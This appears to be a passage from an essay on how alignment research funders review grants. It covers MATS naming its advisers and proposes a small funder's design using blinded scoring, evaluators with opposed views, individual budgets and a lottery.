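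At first MATS didn't name its advisers. One critic said that describing them only by field or employer gave outsiders too little information to judge the process, and that naming them would let people hold someone accountable. MATS replied that advisers would be more honest if they didn't have to fear public pressure or reprisals. The critic suggested naming only those who agreed, as SFF does, and added that anonymous peer review is a fairly recent invention without a great record.

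MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ethan Perez, and five more people who joined them for summer 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its twelve recommenders that year. MATS still keeps individual ratings private, which seems a sensible compromise, because outsiders can now see which schools of thought the advisers come from without finding out who criticised whom. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisers favoured applicants who agreed with them, but MATS could check this itself by asking the advisers what they believe.

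### A design for a small alignment funder

Suppose a funder has $2 million and 80 applications for grants of about $80,000 each. It chose its six evaluators because they disagree about how hard alignment is and which agendas can help.

Before applications open, the evaluators write down their beliefs, agree on criteria and weights, and estimate how likely each agenda's premise is to be true. Each evaluator also writes a defence of the agenda they consider least promising and revises it until two supporters of that agenda accept it.

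Three evaluators read each proposal without the applicant's name or the section on why the work matters. One is a specialist who accepts the premise, one is a specialist who doubts it, and the third is an outsider. They score the proposal's execution without seeing each other's scores. At half an hour per reading, 80 proposals take 120 hours, and the funder may have to pay outside specialists for some of that time. After scoring, the evaluators see the rest of the application, including the applicant's record, and can change a score if they explain why.

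The funder gives $960,000 to the 12 proposals with the highest expected value, based on the agreed premise estimates and the execution scores. Each evaluator then gets $100,000 to spend on any remaining proposal without anyone's approval. The funder then awards $320,000 by lottery to four of the other proposals that passed a minimum execution score. Two evaluators together can stop a grant, but only if they explain how the project could cause serious harm. The remaining $120,000 pays for reviewers and for following up both successful and rejected applicants.

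| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Hiding names at first | Tested for prestige bias at conferences; can't hide an agenda |
| Fixed criteria and weights | Tested in hiring experiments, with weak results; untested for research taste |
| Scoring premise and execution separately | Open Philanthropy used a version in 2016; no comparison with ordinary review |
| Specialists with opposed beliefs, plus an outsider | Untested as a combination |
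| Defending the opposing case | Untested in grantmaking |
| Individual budgets | SFF and Manifund use versions; no controlled comparison |
| Lottery above a threshold | Tested at the British Academy, where more people applied; effects on research unknown |
| Block on harmful projects | Untested |

The design also lets the funder check its own decisions for viewpoint bias. Two specialists score the execution of every proposal, one who accepts its premise and one who doesn't, and their views of the premise shouldn't affect their scores. If these vary as much as they did in the endocrine competition, 80 pairs of scores would give the funder a good chance of detecting an average gap of 0.75 points on a ten-point scale. The funder would probably miss a gap of 0.3 until it had run several rounds.

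A gap between a doubter's and a believer's judgments wouldn't show which specialist was wrong, because the doubter may have been too harsh or the believer too lenient. The funder could show each specialist the other's criticisms, without attribution, and ask whether the criticisms are valid. If believers mostly accept the doubters' criticisms, they were probably too generous the first time.
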